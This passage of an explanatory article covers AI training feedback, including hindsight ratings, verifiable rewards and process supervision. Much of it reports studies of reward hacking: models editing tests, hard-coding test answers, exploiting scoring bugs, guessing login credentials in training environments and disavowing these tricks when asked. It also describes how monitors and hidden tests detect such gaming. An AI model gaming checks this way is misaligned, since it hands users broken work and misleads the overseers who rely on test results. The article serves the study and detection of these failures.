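The researchers also tested two assistants on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants chose questions from a menu, read answers prepared in advance, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep the item or return it.

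| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the assistants were nearly equal, so they did not show that one was much worse. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

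Nobody in the study spent their own money or waited for a delivery, and the researchers chose the requirements. Nearly all the judgments that shaped the assistants came from a language model. To check this simulated judge, the researchers asked 30 people to compare two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching it in all ten scenarios (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

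Shopping is also unusually easy to simulate, because the simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution in a list of features, whereas it has to predict how a landlord will respond to an angry letter. If it wrongly predicts that angry letters work, judges who see the simulated outcomes will learn to prefer those letters, so hindsight will reinforce the mistake.

Still, the experiment shows that developers can correct early, poorly informed judgements without abandoning pairwise comparison, although the choices don't record how much better one option is than the other.

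### Automatic checks for code and mathematics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces RLHF's reward model with a checking function, as *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes. In the simplest version, an answer earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Software checks a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the known one, and a program by running a set of tests.

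Code and mathematics suit this method because checks return a result within seconds, cost little, and are not affected by a confident tone. Zhao and colleagues credit this kind of training with the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use, but say that tasks such as writing research reports or planning trips, which can succeed to varying degrees, still need human judgement.

Training with checks often still compares answers, but no person does the comparing. A common method generates several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 43% chance of containing no correct ones (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If all eight fail or all eight pass, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

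### Passing the test without doing the task

A check measures only what its designer thought to include. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's setup. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so they weren't simply misunderstanding what users wanted.

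*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this behaviour by altering tests so that they contradicted the task's written description. For example, a correct function would return 2, but the altered test required 3. Any program that passed had therefore violated the description. On tasks based on real software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected value was wrong and 54% with contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a particular test or created objects that counted as equal to anything.

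On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. The looser prompts didn't say what to do if the tests and the description disagreed, so some of the cheating may have been due to unclear instructions. The experiment also doesn't show whether training on tests caused the behaviour.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested that question directly. Models received descriptions of trains, some heading east and others west, and had to find the rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". But the checker tested only whether each train got the right direction, so a model could pass by listing the direction of each train, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

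The researchers detected this trick by renaming the trains and checking the same output again, because a list of names fails after the renaming while a real rule still works. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, both trained with verifiable rewards, sometimes submitted lists, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. GPT-5-mini produced no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two copies of the same model with different checkers. As training went on, the copy trained with the original checker more often passed it without finding a rule that still held when the trains were renamed. The other copy, whose checker renamed the trains, almost never did this. This is good evidence that training with a weak check can lead a model to game it, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

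### How much harm leaky tests do

Weak tests don't always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a small programming model on the same 250 tasks. Some copies earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the others for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Under the original tests, 2,821 programs earned rewards but failed the larger set, and nearly half of them were actually wrong. Yet on new tasks, the models trained with the larger set did only 0.2 percentage points better.

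A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out, just like a mistake that all judges share. That makes the small effect Zhang found surprising. It may be partly because the untrained models already made the same errors, and training didn't make them more common. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so the result is weak evidence about larger models or longer training.

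*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a wider dispute over whether training tolerates a checker's errors or amplifies them. Both could happen, probably depending on whether the same error recurs across tasks. The train puzzles all had the same loophole, so a model that learned to list answers could use the trick on every one, whereas a bug that slips past three tests on one programming task may not work on the next.

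Developers of leading models have also had this problem. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some environments used to train Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded the models for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in computer-use environments kept out of training. The company audited all its computer-use environments and removed the affected ones from future training runs. It says Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

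### How developers detect gaming

One way to detect gaming is to keep some tests hidden. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a file reader to an operating system. The tests that the agents could see checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, visible tests might check searching and grouping separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The researchers measured

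gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 43 points. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs. Among the worst 10% of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

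*SpecBench* attributes the whole gap to gaming, but some of it probably reflects limited ability. Making features work together is harder than building them separately, and weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if many of the failures were genuine mistakes. Either way, a developer who relied on the visible tests would overestimate how well the program works.

Another method is to run a suspect program and a known correct one, then compare their behaviour. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this with 873 software repairs from a public training set. All had passed their tests, but 19.4% behaved differently from the correct repair in a situation mentioned in the original bug report. Many of those differences were harmless, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 repairs to be wrong. Estimates based on a second review ranged from 6.4%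 to 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts. One of the wrong repairs detected the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a prepared table.

Developers can also plant known loopholes in tasks, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does, so that software can flag any agent that uses one. This shows how often an agent cheats when it has the chance, but it can't reveal loopholes that nobody planted. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching for faults in the checker before training starts.

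Language models detect cheating less reliably on complicated work. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on repairs to large projects. Prevention sometimes worked better. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, though agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks. Letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

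### Judging the steps or the result

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a check of the final answer will still reward it. This is one reason researchers proposed process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, released a large set of human judgements of single steps in mathematical solutions. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper showed that such feedback could improve reasoning.

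Later, checking only the result proved very successful because software can do it cheaply and at scale. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off as researchers now see it. A reliable check of the result is hard to game, but it doesn't show which step helped. Feedback on every step is more informative, but it usually comes from a trained model that can be biased and gamed.

A solution's final answer also influences models that score its steps. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested several of these models on flawed solutions. They rejected 70% to 94% of the solutions with a wrong final answer, but only 42% to 68% of those with a correct one.

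Neither feedback on results nor feedback on reasoning steps has clearly proved better. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the model stopped learning from rewards based only on results after a few training steps, even though the rewards were exact. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that combining feedback on reasoning steps and results worked best in the settings it tested.

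When work takes months to show results, judging the steps may be the only practical option. An experienced founder can check whether a business plan includes the cost of staff long before the business succeeds or fails. But she is then judging how the plan looks, so she may still miss a flaw or predict badly.

### Obstacles to using real results

Developers could in principle wait for real outcomes instead of using judges or simulations, but outcomes can be slow to arrive. The research ideas that Si and colleagues followed took up to three months each, and a developer may have replaced a model by the time such results come in.

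Luck is a further difficulty. Suppose one letter to a landlord gets the boiler mended within a month 60% of the time and another does so 55% of the time. If one tenant sends each letter, the possible results are:

- Only the better letter works: 0.60 × 0.45 = 27%
- Only the worse letter works: 0.55 × 0.40 = 22%
- Both work or both fail: 51%

When only one letter works, it is the worse letter 45% of the time. A developer would need about 1,530 tenants per letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Training can combine results from many different letters, but only if tenants report those results, and tenants whose boilers are still broken may be more likely to complain.

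The cause of a result can also be unclear, since a landlord might have mended the boiler anyway. Giving tenants one of the two letters at random deals with that problem, but it is less useful when advice builds up over time. If a woman consults a chatbot forty times in a year and her business then fails, the failure doesn't show which answer was bad, or whether any of them was.

Developers cannot give patients dangerous doses to find out which answers lead to harm. Liang and colleagues used simulation partly because exposing real people to the consequences is ethically and practically difficult. Simulation avoids the harm, but someone has to know enough about the danger to include it.

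Even a fast and reliable measurement can leave out something important. One of the wrong repairs Rajan found removed a login system's requirement for an encrypted connection. It passed every test because none checked for encryption. A person comparing two repairs might have noticed, since people can object to things that nobody listed in advance. However, the developers who compared secure and vulnerable programs usually missed the difference.

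The shopping formula has a similar gap. If a customer's old television is perfectly good, the best advice may be to keep it. But a chatbot that gives this advice scores 0, while one that sells her the cheapest suitable television scores 1.
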